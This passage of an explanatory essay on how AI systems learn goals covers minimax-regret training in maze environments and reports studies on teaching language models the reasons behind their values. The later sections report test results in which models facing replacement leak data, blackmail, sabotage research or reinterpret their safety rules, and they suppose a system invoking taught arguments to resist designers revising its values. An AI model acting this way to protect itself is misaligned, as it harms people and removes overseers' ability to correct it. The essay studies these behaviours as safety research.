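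G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ), where the maximum is over all policies π′

Standard training looks for the policy with the highest average V over a fixed mixture of mazes. *Minimax expected regret* instead looks for the policy whose worst regret is smallest. An adversary chooses the mixture of mazes, Λ, that makes the policy's expected regret as large as possible, and training looks for the policy that minimises this:

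min over π of [ max over Λ of G(π; Λ) ]

Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the training mazes, and the mouse scores 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 otherwise:

| Policy | Average score in training | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the cheese | 1 | 0 |
| Go to the corner | 0.99 | 1 |

In practice, training stops once a policy is good enough. If that means within 0.01 of the best average, standard training may produce either the policy that goes to the cheese or the one that goes to the corner. Under minimax regret, the corner policy is as bad as a policy can be, because the adversary can fill the training set with mazes where the cheese is outside the corner.

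Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove both points in general. A maze is *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the wrong goal does badly at the right one in that maze. If the share of distinguishing mazes in training, α, is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates, ε, standard training can return a policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly after release and does badly at the right one. The result doesn't show how likely this is.

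The guarantee for minimax regret takes three steps:

1. The policy can see which maze it is in, so some policy is best in every maze and has zero regret everywhere.
2. The smallest possible worst regret is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of it has an expected regret of at most ε on any mixture of mazes.
3. The mazes the agent meets after release are one such mixture, so there too it comes within ε of the best possible score.

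### Keys and Chests

The researchers tested the idea in three sets of mazes:

| Environment | Usual training maze | Test maze |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish apart |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests |

In Keys and Chests, a mouse earns a reward only by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. With ten chests and three keys, every key is worth collecting. If there are instead ten keys and three chests, a mouse that has learned to value keys wastes time collecting ones it can't use.

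Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing mazes in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Standard training needed a share of about 10% to produce the right goal in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish.

Two methods approximated the adversary. One keeps a collection of the mazes on which the agent's regret seems highest and trains on them again. The other, ACCEL, also creates similar mazes by making small random changes to these. In Cheese in the Corner, agents trained with every version of both methods learned the right goal when 1% of mazes were distinguishing, while standard training failed at that level.

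The methods need an estimate of regret, which depends on knowing the best possible score in each maze. The researchers tried using the exact best score and, separately, the highest score the agent had achieved in that maze. With exact scores, ACCEL was robust in all three environments, even when only one maze in 100,000 was distinguishing. It did worse than standard training in Keys and Chests when it used the agent's own best score.

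Suppose, for example, that a maze has three chests, and the agent spends so long collecting keys that it has never opened more than one. Its true regret is 3 − 1 = 2 chests. But the estimate is based on the agent's own best result, which is one chest, so its estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0. The adversary therefore drops the maze, and the agent never gets the practice that would correct its goal. The agent is unlikely to succeed by chance in mazes with few chests, so this error is most common in the mazes needed to correct its goal.

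The charity's system would make the equivalent mistake if it judged how well Ana's life could go by the best outcome on record for people like her. If nobody in her position has ever had an education, the system would estimate that she is missing very little. Nobody can calculate the best possible life for Ana the way designers can calculate the best route through a maze.

The method also depends on having distinguishing mazes to train on. When training provided none, ACCEL succeeded only in versions that could create them through random changes.

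### Regret needs a correct reward

The guarantee also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly these cases. For a revised value, the guarantee depends mostly on this assumption.

If people judge the charity's system by whether Ana is satisfied, a system that pursues satisfaction has no regret when its advice keeps her satisfied, while a system that pursues real options has high regret. Training with minimax regret would then focus on cases like Ana's and teach the system to pursue satisfaction, which is the wrong objective.

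The method becomes much more useful if the designers first put the new account into the reward. A system that still pursues satisfaction then has high regret on both Ana and Ben, so the adversary would fill the training set with people like them. The designers would not have to work out in advance which cases the old and new accounts treat differently, but they would need a way to score the system's advice about those cases. They would also be retraining the system, not just explaining the new account to it.

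None of the maze experiments changed the reward partway through, so they test only new situations. Thorough training on the old account might even make a revision harder. Ordinary training gives the system no feedback about anyone like Ana, so the new account has no earlier verdict to reverse, whereas minimax regret training on satisfaction reinforces the old verdict on her many times. This difficulty is plausible because the agents that learned to find coloured shapes kept goals from earlier training, but nobody has tested it for this method.

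### The cheese experiment

The third approach tells the system why one action is better than another, instead of leaving it to work this out from feedback on its behaviour. Developers of language models often write a specification of how a model should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec, and then train the model on conversations that follow it. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage between training on general text and training on example conversations. In this stage, the model trains on a large set of artificial documents that discuss the specification and the reasons for it.

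In their simplest experiment, Li and colleagues used example conversations that express cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone with these preferences might value affordability, might value things associated with America, or might only have opinions about cheese. Li and colleagues wrote one specification that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by American values. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each specification, then trained both copies on the same cheese conversations.

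The model that had read about affordability preferred cheaper items in other areas, such as art, transport and fashion. The other model gave more pro-American answers to questions about politics and culture. Models that read the reasons in the documents but were not trained on the cheese examples showed these values less strongly.

This resembles the problem with S and C, which both fit the same examples. Documents that explain *why* the people in those examples are flourishing might lead a model to the options account, even if its training data includes no label for anyone like Ana.

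But Li and colleagues gave the model the explanation before the examples. Designers who revise an explanation start with a model that has already absorbed a different one or formed one by itself. The corresponding experiment would take the model that values affordability and give it documents arguing that its cheese preferences were about America all along. Li and colleagues do not report trying this.

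### From conversation to action

The same researchers then tested a more serious behaviour, *agentic misalignment*, in which a model acting on its own does something unethical to protect itself or its goals. In the test, the model manages a company's email and discovers that the company may replace it. It could prevent this by doing harm, such as by leaking company data or endangering an employee.

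The example conversations were all short chats, in which the model did not act on its own. For comparison, the researchers also trained models on chats that included written-out reasoning, without the extra documents. The average rates of harmful action were:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Chats with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then chats | 5% | 7% |

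Qwen3-32B approached zero harmful actions when trained on enough chats without the documents, as long as the chats included written-out reasoning. At that point the test was too easy to show whether the documents still added anything.

The specification also addressed the motives directly, explaining why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and drawing on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about a model's own ending. The models had therefore already encountered the subject of the email task, though not the task itself. A better test of a general grasp of reasons would involve a temptation that the documents did not cover.

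Li and colleagues also compared three specifications with the same five rules. One contained only the rules, the second added the values behind them, and the third added many detailed subrules. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour. The most relevant result concerns what the researchers call *policy misuse*, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action:

| Specification | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
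|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and reasons | 2% | 0% |

Explaining the reasons for the rules nearly eliminated policy misuse, which is a bad reinterpretation of a rule. A model that knows what a rule is for can presumably recognise a reading that defeats its purpose. The experiment included no good reinterpretations, so it cannot show whether these models became better at judging new readings or just less willing to consider them.

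### "Teaching Claude Why"

Anthropic reports similar results for its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They measured how often a model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime when doing so would serve its goals. The average rate for Claude Sonnet 4 was 22%.

The obvious remedy was to train the model on similar temptations. The researchers collected about 10,000 examples in which it did not give in, and these reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new answers with an added instruction that encouraged the model to think about its values, and removed the instruction before training. The model still resisted every temptation in these examples, but now it tended to explain why. Training on them worked much better. In the table, a token is a word or part of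 a word:

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra data | – | 22% |
| Resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Resists and explains its values | 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advises people who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the last row's data, a *user* faces the ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice, so the examples look quite unlike the tests. Training on this data worked as well as training on about 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests. It also produced the best score for overall misbehaviour on a broader automated assessment.

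In the final step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra data. This supports the view that the principles in the answers caused the improvement, although the rewritten answers may also have been better in other ways. "Reasons" here means the explanation the model gives to the user, not its private reasoning, which the researchers had turned off in these examples.

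Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on artificial documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. On the blackmail test alone, this reduced the rate from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. In a smaller model, the advantage survived later reinforcement learning, which is desirable unless designers decide to revise the values they trained.

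Two other findings suggest that the new values did not affect all of the model's behaviour. In one of the sabotage tests, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the prompt called the AI by a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?". If changing only a name or pronoun can weaken the link between a model and its trained values, describing one of those values differently might do so too.

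The tests cover only certain kinds of wrongdoing, and Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not test. They also do not fully understand why the methods work.

### Could good reasons make a revision harder?

Both studies measured whether fixed values carried over to new situations, and neither gave a model a revised account of something it already valued. Reasons could make a later revision easier or harder, depending on what they justify.

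Suppose the designers had taught the charity's system that flourishing is satisfaction, and had given as the reason that nobody else can know what is good for a person. The new account would then conflict with both the system's criterion and its argument for that criterion. If the designers said that Ana was not flourishing, the system could use the argument they taught it to reply that they have no standing to judge. A system that had learned only from examples would have less to say in defence of the old account.

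Suppose the designers had instead taught the system that satisfaction is usually good evidence of how someone's life is going, because people notice when things go badly for them. That reason allows for an exception, since people who have never had an alternative may not notice what they lack. Sen's argument about contented poverty would then extend what the system already believes. Designers who expect to revise a value would do better to teach the purpose of their current account, and where they suspect it may fail, than to teach the best possible defence of it.

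The most effective instruction in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments partly has this quality. It described a model that admits uncertainty about the right course of action, argues openly against rules it finds unjust, and leaves the final decision to people. If that attitude extended to a model's own values, the charity's system could object to the new account of flourishing, perhaps pointing out the problem with Ben, and still act on it once the designers had heard the objection. But the training examples were about temptations to break rules, and a model might treat a change to its own values differently.

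Researchers could test this inexpensively on the cheese models. They could teach one model only the preferences and another the preferences with reasons, then give both the same well-argued revision and count how many documents it takes to change each model's choices. They would also need to try a badly argued revision as a control.
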